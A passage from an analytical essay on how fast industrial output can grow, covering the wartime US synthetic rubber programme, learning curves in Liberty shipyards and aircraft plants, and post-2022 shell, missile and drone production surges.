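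Denain and Rivière also point out that it took four years to build this industry despite urgent need and ample government money. That is a fair count from the first plans of 1940 to the plateau of 1944, but it includes the time lost after Jones cancelled the first programme. The period from Pearl Harbor to the second quarter of 1944, about two and a half years, is a better guide to how long the work took once the government had decided to do it, although the programme still benefited from prewar research and planning.

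### The limits of the rubber programme

Synthetic rubber never fully replaced natural rubber. Manufacturers had to blend the two in almost every product, and for some uses synthetic rubber did not work at all. The national stock of natural rubber fell from a peak of 634,000 tons in April 1942 to about 94,000 at the end of 1944. Field thinks the stock would have run out that year if Britain and the United States had not diverted rubber from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. Natural rubber was thus a vitamin part that the programme had to import, and the stockpile limited how long the new plants could be useful.

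The programme also cost far more to run than its output would have been worth at prewar prices. Field puts running costs at about $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. At the prewar price of 20 cents a pound, the 753,000 tons made in 1944 would have been worth about $337 million. On those figures, the industry consumed more than twice the value of its output, excluding construction costs. This made sense in a war, when there was no other source of rubber, but an industry that consumes more than it produces can grow only while the rest of the economy supplies the difference.

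Field argues that the country could have avoided the synthetic rubber programme by stockpiling. Buying natural rubber equal to the whole wartime output of synthetic would have cost about $600 million, plus $180 million for storage, compared with about $2.2 billion to build and run the plants. The weak point in this argument is the price, because the purchase would have been 1.34 million tons, more than the country imported in all of 1941, and Jones later claimed that heavy buying would have led growers to hold back rubber in the hope of higher prices. Field replies that growers had a lot of spare capacity and that the threat of a synthetic industry gave Jones bargaining power. Field makes a strong case for a larger stockpile, though perhaps not for one large enough to make every synthetic plant unnecessary.

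The attempt to grow rubber in the United States shows how much the starting date matters. Guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, takes four years to mature. In 1930 Major Dwight D. Eisenhower recommended that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of it, enough for about 71,000 tons of rubber a year, but nothing came of it. Congress funded a guayule programme in March 1942, and farmers ploughed under most of the crop before it yielded much. Chemical plants took months to build, so they were still worth starting in 1942.

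### Other new plants and the industries that supplied them

Production of several other materials grew in a similar way. Output of magnesium, which the military needed for incendiary bombs, reached about 340 million pounds in 1944, nearly 50 times the 1939 level. Production of high-octane aviation fuel more than doubled every year after 1941. The next table compares these cases with the basic industries, using the War Production Board's figures.

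| Product | Period | Growth factor | Average doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | 1941–1944 | 90 | 5.5 months |
| Magnesium | 1939–1944 | nearly 50 | 11 months |
| Aviation fuel, 100-octane | 1941–1944 | more than 8 | under 12 months |
| Aluminium ingot | 1941–1943 | 2.9 | 15 months |
| Electricity | 1939–1944 | 1.8 | 6 years |
| Steel ingot | 1940–1944 | 1.3 | 10 years |
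| Refined copper | 1941–1944 | 1.01 | no meaningful growth |

Some products made in smaller quantities grew even faster. Output of the insecticide DDT went from 1,000 pounds a month in April 1943 to 2 million pounds a month at the end of 1944, doubling in less than two months on average. But 2 million pounds is about 900 tons, which is tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of tons of rubber. Synthetic rubber is the fastest case of growth from new plant among the industries that reached a large scale.

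Synthetic rubber, like aluminium, could grow so quickly because the rest of the economy supplied it. Its 51 plants cost $700 million, about 1 per cent of the $62.8 billion of facilities that the United States put in place between 1941 and 1944. The steel and electricity industries were already huge, and their output grew far more slowly, though the government did not try to double it.

Even the small industries competed for inputs. Each ton of aluminium took 20,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the 1.8 billion pounds made in 1943 used about 18 billion, roughly 8 per cent of all the electricity generated that year. Rubber and aviation fuel both needed petroleum, so rubber makers switched partly to alcohol to leave more petroleum for fuel. That pushed alcohol needs in 1944 about 10 million gallons above supply, and the government had to draw on its reserves. Toluene could improve aviation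 fuel or make TNT, so when the explosives programme expanded late in 1944, less toluene was left for fuel.

Construction also took workers and materials away from current production. Some of the large projects completed around the beginning of 1944 had taken up to two years. The Board reported that finishing them freed workers and materials, which allowed output of raw materials and munitions to rise.

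## Studies of shipyards and aircraft plants: why output per worker rose

Wartime plants kept improving after they opened. By the end of the Liberty ship programme, large yards needed half or less of the labour per ship that they had needed at first, and the aircraft industry met its 1944 schedules while its workforce shrank. In the formula W = s × u × a × K, such gains belong to a if workers got more out of the same machines, and to K if they had more machines. Output per worker rises in both cases, so economists have used the records of individual yards and plants to separate them.

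### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making a given aircraft model in a given plant falls as a power of the number already built. Economists call this relation Wright's law or the learning curve. If h(n) is the labour needed for the nth aircraft, then

h(n) = h(1) × n^(−b)

Each doubling of the number of aircraft built multiplies the labour per aircraft by 2^(−b). With a 20 per cent fall per doubling, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b = 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the 1,000th about 10,800. The plant must then build another 1,000 to cut the hours per aircraft by another fifth.

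Wright ran American aircraft production during the war and reportedly used his law to forecast costs (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*). Government negotiators also used it when settling aircraft contracts.

The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. Workers may get faster with practice, engineers may simplify the design, managers may rearrange the work, and the company may buy better tools. All of these tend to happen as cumulative output rises, so a plant's costs can follow the curve closely even if its workers learn very little.

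### Days and hours per Liberty ship

Liberty ships seem an ideal test of learning, because 16 yards built 2,580 standard ships to one design. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) compiles the labour and building time for the first and last ships at the four largest yards. The last column of the table shows the average fall in hours each time a yard's Liberty output doubled, calculated from the first and last ships.

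| Yard | Liberty ships | Hours, first ship | Hours, last ship | Days, first ship | Days, last ship | Fall in hours per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship (Los Angeles) | 336 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 | 14% |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 | 13% |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 | 11% |
| Oregon | 330 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 | 8% |

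The famous record of seven days, set at Richmond, was a publicity stunt. The yard's next fastest ship took 25 days.

Building time per ship fell by more than 80 per cent at all four yards, while labour hours per ship fell by between 50 and 73 per cent. Building time fell further because the yards put more people to work on each ship. Calship used about 6,400 hours of labour a day on its first ship and 9,900 on its last. Days per ship therefore measure how quickly a yard could deliver, but overstate the gain in output per worker.

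Much of the time saving came from prefabrication. A yard's output depends mainly on how many ways it has (the berths where workers assemble the hull) and how long each ship occupies one. Liberty yards built large sections of the ship inland of the ways, then used cranes to lift them onto the hull. This freed the ways sooner and made welding easier, since workers could turn the steel plates to a convenient angle. Welding took about a third of the direct labour, because each ship had nearly 600,000 feet of welded joints.

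Costs fell much less than labour hours. Calship's first Liberty ship cost $3.8 million and its last $2.7 million, a fall of 29 per cent, while hours fell 73 per cent. Higher wages may explain part of the gap, but a ship also needs steel, engines and equipment, and learning to weld faster does not save much on those.

Searle, who introduced these figures to economists in 1945, found that hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output. The rate of decline varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management mattered. The calculated rates in the table are at or below the bottom of his range, partly because all four yards used more labour on their last ship than on their best one. At Oregon, the last ship took 530,000 hours and the best took 294,000. A simple learning curve cannot produce this rise, since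 cumulative output never falls.

### Learning or more capital?

In 1965 the economist Rapping estimated how much of the gain came from experience. He combined data from fifteen yards in a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs used:

y = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

Here y is a yard's monthly deliveries, L is hours of labour, Y is cumulative output and t is time. W is the number of ways, which Rapping used to represent capital. In the earlier formula, W meant weapons output. Rapping estimated A, λ, α, β and γ from the data. The important one is γ, because doubling cumulative output multiplies monthly deliveries by 2^γ when ways and labour stay the same.

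Rapping's estimates of γ averaged 0.23, or about 17 per cent more output per doubling of experience, with a range from 11 to 34 per cent. Calendar time made no significant difference once he included experience. The economist Robert Lucas later called the Liberty ship data "the best evidence I know of" on productivity gains made on the job. Rapping had urged "extreme caution" in interpreting the results.

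The weak point in Rapping's equation is W, the number of ways at a yard. It hardly changed, so Rapping in effect treated capital as almost constant. Thompson found in the Maritime Commission's records that capital had grown a great deal. The first two authorisations for Calship, in January and April 1941, came to $9.1 million and paid for 14 ways and their supporting facilities. This was a third of what the Commission eventually approved for the yard. In January 1942, after workers had started 19 ships, it approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication and welding facilities. In June, with 50 ships started, it approved another $1.9 million for larger cranes and more welding equipment.

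Cumulative output rose at the same time as this investment, so if a regression omits the cranes, its estimate of the effect of experience includes their effect too. Crane capacity also varied between yards, averaging 41 tons per way at four yards with above-average productivity and 27 tons at three less productive yards.

In his 1997 paper, Thompson makes two further objections to the learning interpretation. Calship started its first ship while much of the yard was still under construction, so early crews worked without equipment that later ones had. He estimates that low productivity on the first dozen or so ships could explain perhaps half of the wartime gain. Quality also fell. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some disastrous, and ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. Thompson blames the fractures on poor supervision and bad welding by workers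 whose pay rewarded speed.

Those who attribute the gains to learning can reply that the new equipment also resulted from experience, because managers discovered what they needed by building ships. A vice-chairman of the Maritime Commission told Congress that yards were always thinking of something new they wanted. Thompson answers that Calship's major investments directly followed unexpected increases in the shipbuilding programme. The yard won a contract for 109 more ships on the day the Commission approved the January 1942 expansion. This timing is good evidence of why the money arrived, but weaker evidence of how managers knew which cranes and welding machines to buy.

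The 1997 paper concluded that learning explained almost none of the productivity gain at Calship after accounting for capital, quality, running hours and other changes. Thompson (2001), the journal version, is more cautious, reporting that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital data and that yards achieved part of the productivity gain at the expense of quality. This conclusion is safer because the detailed accounts cover only one yard, and capital rose so closely with cumulative output that their effects are hard to separate.

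### Whether knowledge fades

If experience raises productivity, a plant could lose some of the gain when workers leave or production slows. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested this with the Liberty shipyards by allowing older production to count for less than recent production. They concluded that knowledge acquired through production depreciates rapidly, so cumulative output overstates how much of it a yard still has.

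Suppose a plant makes 100 aircraft a month and loses 5 per cent of its accumulated experience each month, the rate a later study estimated for Lockheed's airliners. Its effective experience approaches 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 aircraft, or 20 months of output. At that point each month's production only replaces the experience lost, and labour per aircraft stops falling. Without that loss, it would keep falling, but ever more slowly.

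Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting using primary records from the National Archives, which let him control for changes in the mix of ships. He found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none. Yards often switched to other types of ship, and without that control the effects of switching could easily be mistaken for lost knowledge. The higher labor hours on the last Liberty ships are therefore weak evidence of forgetting.

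### Aircraft plants near capacity

The aircraft industry offers more plants and more varied demand. Ilzetzki used monthly reports on 61 plants that made 83 models, in 204 combinations of plant and model that he calls production lines. The reports record the direct labour in the last aircraft each line delivered that month, including work done elsewhere on its parts, so a plant could not appear more productive just by subcontracting work.

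After January 1942, hours worked and floor space each grew by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of aircraft produced grew by a factor of about 3.5. Output per combined unit of labour and capital therefore rose by about 40 per cent. Measured by aircraft weight, which rose as bombers replaced trainers, the increase was roughly 250 per cent.

Ilzetzki mainly objects that the older learning studies may have reversed cause and effect. The government bought more aircraft from plants that it expected to deliver quickly, so productive plants got more orders and accumulated more output. He found that lines with high cumulative output at the end of the war in Europe had already been more productive 16 months earlier. In a standard learning regression, current experience was also correlated with high productivity during the previous year, which experience gained later cannot have caused.

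To get around this, he looked for changes in demand unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing. He grouped aircraft into six types, such as fighters, bombers and transports, and predicted demand for each production line from the output of all other lines making the same type. The method assumes that military needs decided the balance between types. The wartime record supports this assumption. Lend-Lease orders raised fighter production early on, bomber orders surged in 1942 and 1943, and demand for transports rose with the Pacific landings and the invasion of Italy.

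On average, a line that received 1 per cent more demand raised its output per hour by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. Output per combined unit of labour and floor space rose by a similar amount, so extra buildings do not explain the gain. The gain also remained after controlling for equipment purchases and longer running hours, which was not possible in the older shipyard studies. Plants therefore met roughly a third of the additional demand through higher productivity and the rest with more labour and capital.

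Plants that were already using their capital heavily at the start of the war responded more strongly. Their gain in output per hour was 60 per cent larger than at other plants, and their gain in output per combined unit of labour and capital was twice as large. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with idle shifts can meet a new order by hiring, but one that already runs long hours finds further hiring expensive, so it has more reason to pay for a new method.

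He identifies three ways in which plants adapted. The most important, according to historical accounts, was the move to line production, which placed machines in the order of the operations, kept parts moving through them, and balanced the feeder lines so that each made the right number of parts. Aircraft companies had avoided it because peacetime orders were too small and irregular to pay for the change. A Ford executive who visited the Consolidated factory in San Diego compared the work there to a tailor cutting a suit. The Martin company's conveyor line in Baltimore, reported in 1941, halved the labour on the parts it assembled.

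Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers and company reports for new methods and found them at nearly half of the plants by the end of the war. Plants with more past output were more likely to adopt new methods a year later, but only if they had been running near capacity. This evidence is only suggestive, since companies that advertised their methods may appear more innovative than those that did not.

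The median plant also increased the share of hours it outsourced to feeder plants, from 10 to 30 per cent. These plants were often in small towns with spare labour, and they assembled sections such as wingtips for the main factory. When demand rose, plants near capacity outsourced more, while others hardly did. The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Ilzetzki estimates that 1 per cent more demand raised the outsourced share of hours by 10 percentage points, a rate that could not continue for even a 10 per cent rise in demand. Outsourcing may not have raised productivity. Many executives interviewed after the war said that supervising subcontractors was more trouble than it was worth.

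Absence was a serious problem during the long working weeks of 1943. The median plant lost about 5 per cent of its hours to absence at the start of the year and 7 per cent by the end. On the day after Christmas, 26 per cent of Boeing's employees stayed away. Companies paid for childcare and buses, offered prizes for perfect attendance, and sent nurses to visit absent workers. When demand rose, absence and resignations increased less at plants with long working hours than at others. Ilzetzki takes this as a sign that managers under pressure dealt with the problem. Better attendance increased production, but its effect on output per hour is less clear, because the productivity figures exclude missed hours.

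Chodorow-Reich's *Discussion* (2021), which comments on an early version of Ilzetzki's study, lists the general difficulties of this research. Growth can raise productivity, productivity can cause growth, and physical productivity is hard to measure. Ilzetzki's method removes much of the uncertainty about which causes which, and counting aircraft of the same model helps with measurement. The method's main limitation is that it cannot measure improvements shared by all production lines, because it compares the lines with one another. If plants copied one another's methods, the total effect of demand was larger than he estimates.

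Ilzetzki's evidence also does not show whether experience or current scale matters. The two rose together, and once he controls for current production, past production has only a brief effect. He does not regard this as a rejection of learning by doing. The reports stopped after the war, so he could not check whether the gains lasted, though patent data suggest that some did. Among plants that had started near capacity, 10 per cent higher wartime output was associated with about 1.3 per cent more patents over the following decade.

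### Experience or the passage of time

A plant that stops growing would show whether past output affects productivity separately from current output. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month in September. Production had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour per car kept falling. At Boeing's Seattle plant, by contrast, Mishina found that productivity stopped growing when production of the B-17 slowed. Lafond and colleagues discuss both cases and find that Mishina's result does not hold across their larger dataset.

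Their question is how much of the fall in costs came from experience with a product and how much would have happened anyway as time passed. They use the equation

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here c is the unit cost, Z is cumulative output, b measures the effect of experience and a is the yearly rate at which costs fall for other reasons, such as better materials or ideas from other industries. In peacetime the two effects are almost impossible to separate. Output usually grows at a steady rate, so experience increases steadily with time. Falling prices also attract more buyers, which makes low costs look like a result of high output.

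Ignoring the effect of time can greatly overstate the effect of experience. Suppose that b is 0.15, so experience alone cuts costs by 10 per cent per doubling, and that a, the rate at which costs fall with time, is also 0.15 a year. If output grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year, costs fall at a rate of 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.30 a year. An economist who ignores time would credit all of this to experience, estimate b as 0.30 and conclude that each doubling cuts costs by 19 per cent. If output grows at a rate of only 0.1 a year, the same mistake gives a b of 1.65, or a 68 per cent fall per doubling. A learning rate measured in one period can therefore be wrong for another, even if the factory has not changed.

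The war made separation possible because orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Price had little influence on how much the armed forces bought. When the War Production Board restated its criteria for placing contracts in March 1942, speed of delivery came first and price was no longer on the list. Officials also renegotiated contracts after the work was done, which left companies little reason to cut costs except the hope of further orders. The design still has a weakness, because efficient companies may have won more work.

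Lafond and colleagues assembled 152 monthly series of labour per unit for aircraft, ships and Ford products. They collected early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and price indices for branches of the War Department. They also estimated how much experience manufacturers had before the war, putting prewar aircraft production at about 60,000 planes, a fifth of the wartime total.

Lafond and colleagues found that experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the average fall in costs, and their 2022 journal article again describes the two as important "in roughly similar proportions". The rates varied greatly between products, so the average is a poor guide to any one weapon.

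The wartime study's experience term still covers everything that increased along with a product's output, including research and specialised tools, and its time term may include effects of the war itself. In an earlier study of manufacturing plants, Bahk and Gort found that the effect of calendar time disappeared once they accounted for the age of the machinery, which suggests that much of what looks like general progress comes with new equipment. The wartime study acknowledges that its model assumes labour and capital needs per unit fall at the same rate, which is doubtful during a huge expansion of plant. Its finding is strong evidence that large orders speed up cost reductions, but it doesn't answer Thompson's question of how much of the gain workers and managers would have achieved with the original equipment.

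### How much growth learning can supply

Even if the whole learning curve reflected better methods, its contribution to growth would shrink once output levelled off. The next table applies a 20 per cent curve to two plants that each make 1,000 aircraft in their first year. One keeps making 1,000 a year, while the other doubles its output every year. The table shows how much the labour needed per aircraft falls from the end of one year to the end of the next.

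| Year | Fall in hours, level output | Fall in hours, output doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 12% | 24% |
| 4 | 9% | 22% |
| 5 | 7% | 21% |
| 10 | 3% | 20% |

The plant with level output needs a smaller workforce each year, much as the American aircraft industry did in 1944. If it keeps all its workers instead, it can increase output, but only slowly. Let the plant use a fixed amount of labour, L hours a year. Its cumulative output Z then grows at the rate

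dZ/dt = (L / h(1)) × Z^b

Solving this gives cumulative output proportional to t^(1/(1−b)) and yearly output proportional to t^(b/(1−b)), where t is the time since production began. With b = 0.32, yearly output grows as t^0.47, so it doubles each time t grows about 4.3-fold. A plant that has been running for a year doubles its rate of output after another 3.3 years and doubles it again after 14 more. If experience accounts for only half of the curve, as the average in the wartime data suggests, b is 0.16 and t must grow about 37-fold for each doubling.

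A new model returns part of the work to the steep early part of the learning curve. This explains how productivity could fall in manufacturing as a whole, as Field finds, while individual plants improved. Frequent model changes keep percentage gains in productivity high, but also keep labour per aircraft high.

An industry that keeps adding plant avoids the slowdown because its cumulative output keeps doubling. On the curve above, each doubling would cut labour per unit by about a fifth for as long as the industry grew. Total cost per unit would fall by less, as at Calship, where materials and equipment made up a growing share of each ship's cost as the hours fell.

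## Recent production surges and factory construction times

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Western arms makers a sudden rise in demand like the one American factories faced in 1940. Governments ordered more weapons and paid to expand factories, but they did not turn their car industries over to war work. In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, Loidolt (2025) calls this a surge, meaning a temporary rise in production that leaves the civilian economy alone. Such a surge barely changes the share of national output that goes to weapons. The US Army spent $4.5 billion on making 155-millimetre shells, its standard artillery round, between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). That is about $1.2 billion a year, or less than a hundredth of one per cent of American national output, whereas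 war production took 40 per cent in 1943.

Denain and Rivière estimate that the annual growth multiplier for American and European shell output rose from about 1.0 before the invasion to 1.7 after it, a doubling time of 16 months. The multiplier for world production of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video, rose from 1.11 to 1.32, a doubling time of 30 months. Both grew more slowly than all four Second World War cases in the same comparison, the slowest of which was Soviet tanks at 1.91. Denain and Rivière treat satellites, weight-loss drugs and the demand shocks of the Covid-19 pandemic separately, as more distant comparisons.

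### American shells

The U.S. Army made about 14,000 155 mm shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) examined the shortfall in July 2026. An Army official confirmed that month that output was still 36,000, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. Growth from 14,000 to 36,000 in 49 months means a doubling time of three years.

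Most of that growth came early. The Army's plants doubled output in 2023 to more than 28,000 shells a month, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. From the end of 2023 to March 2026, output rose by less than a third, which implies a doubling time of about six years.

Official forecasts slipped repeatedly. Early in 2024 the Army expected to make 70,000 to 80,000 shells a month by the end of that year. In May its secretary, Christine Wormuth, was "confident" of reaching 100,000 by then, according to Roaten, in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported that in June 2025, with output at 40,000, the Army still expected to miss its October deadline by only a few months. An Army spokesman then moved the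 date to mid-2026 and blamed supply chains and raw materials, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. Output had meanwhile fallen from 40,000 to 36,000, though officials may have counted differently.

Much of the delay comes from the number of plants a shell passes through. One plant forges and machines the steel body. Another fills it with explosive, assembles it and packs it, while the fuze, primer and propellant often come from elsewhere. Defense News' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the Inspector General called the steel bodies the limiting factor. The next table gives monthly output of bodies at the four plants, from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

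| Plant | Goal per month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

The three working plants together made about 46,000 bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. Some of the extra bodies may have been in stock or in transit, but the gap suggests that the supply of steel bodies was not the only limit. The Army also missed its goal for filling and packing. It now expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, after modernizing a plant in Iowa and opening two more in Arkansas and Kansas. The Kansas plant will handle 12,000 a month at full capacity, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*.

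The Mesquite plant is the most instructive failure because the building went up quickly. The Army issued the contract to General Dynamics in November 2022, and the plant opened 18 months later with highly automated lines. By March 2026 it had cost the Army $469 million and had not made one acceptable shell body. According to the Inspector General, quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), the company tried to save time by buying production equipment for an older shell, the M107, and then tried to adapt it to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Officials knew the process was unproven but expected it to be faster than ordering new machines.

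General Dynamics now plans to spend $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment, according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites. The Army expects 20,000 bodies a month from the plant instead of 30,000, and hopes other suppliers will make another 9,000 by December 2028, more than six years after the original contract.

### European shells

Europe started from a higher level and grew faster. At the start of the full-scale war, the European Union's industry could make 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year, according to Abramovych's *НАТО наростить виробництво артилерійських снарядів до 4 мільйонів на рік*. *EU produces more than 2 million shells per year* reports that the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, put production at more than 2 million a year in February 2026. Production therefore grew five- to sevenfold in four years, doubling every 18 to 21 months.

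Adding the American figures gives a combined annual multiplier of 1.4 to 1.5 over the four years, somewhat below Denain and Rivière's 1.7, which may cover a shorter period of faster growth. The European figures are also less reliable than the American ones, because they come from officials reporting progress and may mix factory capacity with actual output. NATO (2026) projects that the whole alliance will be able to make about 4 million shells a year in 2027, almost twice the 2025 figure, after investing $37 billion in its arms industry over the past year.

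Some countries have increased production much more slowly than Europe as a whole. France took about four years to double its output, from 30,000 shells in 2022 to 60,000 a year now. In November 2026 it ordered an expansion to 150,000 a year by 2029, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026). The plant needs a new explosive-casting installation, two more machining units and a supply of shell bodies. The only French company that can forge the bodies, Forges de Tarbes, went into receivership on 26 October 2026, two weeks before the order. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026) reports that the state is talking to four possible buyers. A surge that relies on one forge can stall if the forge runs into financial trouble, even when the government is willing and able to pay for the shells.

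Explosives and propellant are another limit because they need specialised chemical plants. On the day Mesquite opened, an Army official told Roaten that starting up production of these materials still took a long time. Defence Matters' *Rutte's White House Visit Puts NATO's July Summit Under US Pressure* reports that the German arms maker Rheinmetall and the Romanian government plan a gunpowder plant in Romania worth about €535 million. Officials expected to break ground only in 2026, four years after the demand appeared.

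In Ukraine, by contrast, shell plants lack orders. *Ukraine’s shell factories outpace state orders, arms company chief says* (Mukhina, 2026) cites the head of the manufacturer Ukrainian Armor, who says private companies built the plants under Russian fire without state investment. He says the state spent five months of 2026 on purchasing, which left the factories six months to produce, and that they may stand idle without predictable orders. A manufacturer has an interest in saying this, but the situation he describes recalls the slow expansion of American machine tool builders during the Korean War.

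### Missiles and earlier orders

Loidolt asked why production of some American missiles rose after 2022 while production of others stagnated. He compared four missiles that the US Army manages and the United States gave to Ukraine. Officials moved quickly on contracts for all four, placing a Stinger order, for example, within 20 days of receiving the money. The table gives the results, with doubling times for output calculated from his growth figures.

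| Missile | Purchases before the invasion | Growth in output, 2022–2024 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE (air defence) | more than 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | over 100% | under 2 years |
| GMLRS (guided artillery rocket) | more than 26,000 from 2017 to 2021 | 40% | 4 years |
| Javelin (anti-tank) | barely enough to keep the line running | 14% | nearly 11 years |
| Stinger (portable anti-aircraft) | none by the United States for 18 years | stagnant | |

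Production of the most advanced missile grew fastest, so complexity alone does not explain the differences. Loidolt attributes them to orders placed before the crisis. The maker of the PAC-3 expanded its factory between 2019 and late 2022, so the extra capacity was ready just as demand jumped. The Stinger's maker had to redesign parts that nobody sold any more, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. Officials and the manufacturer estimated that missiles from the May 2022 order would arrive in mid-2026 at the earliest.

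Four cases are too few to prove the point, and Loidolt says they are not a random sample. The Army may also have bought PAC-3 missiles for the same reasons that their production was easier to expand, such as a modern design and a manufacturer already investing in it. Still, the timing of the factory expansion is hard to explain otherwise. The wartime American aircraft programme also depended on early investment in plant.

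Missiles have less in common with civilian products than wartime trucks did. Solid rocket motors, which slowed production of Stinger, Javelin and GMLRS, have no large commercial market, and by one estimate their raw materials and components come from 1,000 lower-tier suppliers. A government that took over car factories would still need those motors. Redirecting a larger share of the economy would probably speed up shell production more than missile production, since forging and machining steel are common industrial skills.

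### Drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone production grew much faster than either. In 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a state plan to produce a million drones a year. In July 2026 he said output was 10 million a year and the next target was 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). If growth from 1 million to 10 million took two to three years, output doubled every 7 to 11 months, about as fast as American military aircraft production did in the early 1940s.

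Independent estimates are much lower. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* cites analysts who think Ukraine made about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and will make 5 or 6 million in 2026. That growth of 25 to 50 per cent implies a doubling time of between 20 months and three years. But UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers and interceptors.

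Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as what Ukraine can make in a year. If the analysts are right about output, the country's drone makers are using only 50 to 60 per cent of that capacity. A deputy defence minister has said that Ukraine could make 20 million a year if its allies paid for them. That would fit with money being the limit, though he was asking for funding at the time.

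According to Denain and Rivière, FPV drone production began in artisan workshops without traditional factory infrastructure and grew to more than 2 million a year. Workshops can make small drones because the work is mainly assembly. Workers at benches join motors, propellers, a battery, a camera and a control board to a frame, so a producer can expand by renting more rooms and hiring more people. By contrast, making a shell body requires a forge press, and filling it with explosive requires a plant that can do so safely.

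The workshops also depend on parts from outside factories. TechRadar reports that Ukraine's targets depend on access to components as well as funding. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to eventually limit drone production worldwide. An assembler that buys its parts can expand very quickly at first because it uses productive capital that its suppliers built up over years of selling to civilian customers, but it is vulnerable if a supplier stops selling.

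Small producers also have shorter runs in which to cut their costs when new models are frequent. The Ukrainian defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, nearly 91 per cent of them from Ukrainian companies. Frequent new models let Ukrainian designers respond to conditions at the front, whereas wartime Soviet policy was to make a few standard types.

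Denain and Rivière's growth figure for the world is lower than Ukraine's because the world total already included many drones made elsewhere. They estimate that the world made 16 million drones in 2025. If Ukraine made 4 million of them and output elsewhere grew at the pre-war rate of 11 per cent, other countries made 10.8 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. For the world total to grow by a factor of 1.32, Ukraine must then have made about 1.3 million in 2024, so its output would have tripled in a year.

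Denain and Rivière label the series as FPV drones, but its growth rate is close to the one they give for all drones, which doubled about every 33 months between 2022 and 2025. I have therefore assumed that it describes the wider market, though this is only a rough reconciliation. Other counts differ more. TechRadar reports Chinese output of about 2 million a year, mostly civilian models for beginners, which seems inconsistent with a world total of 16 million unless the two estimates count different machines.

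### How long a factory takes to build

For most products, workshops cannot keep expanding output for long, so the speed of a surge depends on how quickly new factories open. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, which Denain and Rivière treat as one of the best guides to how long a robot factory would take. They estimate 6 to 9 months for a new factory in China if demand is huge and funding is not a constraint. The usual time there is 10 to 12 months, and equivalent projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Besides constructing the building, a company must install and test precision equipment, develop the production process, and train workers.

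The best Chinese construction times are similar to the seven to nine months that the first American synthetic rubber units took during the war. Construction may still have become faster, since a car factory and a chemical plant are different projects, but the comparison gives little reason to expect that modern builders can finish in a fraction of the time needed then.

Refitting an existing plant is the quickest option in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full change of tooling at an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, citing Ford's 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant, which took 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. In China, refitting seems to save little time because new factories can be built about as fast.

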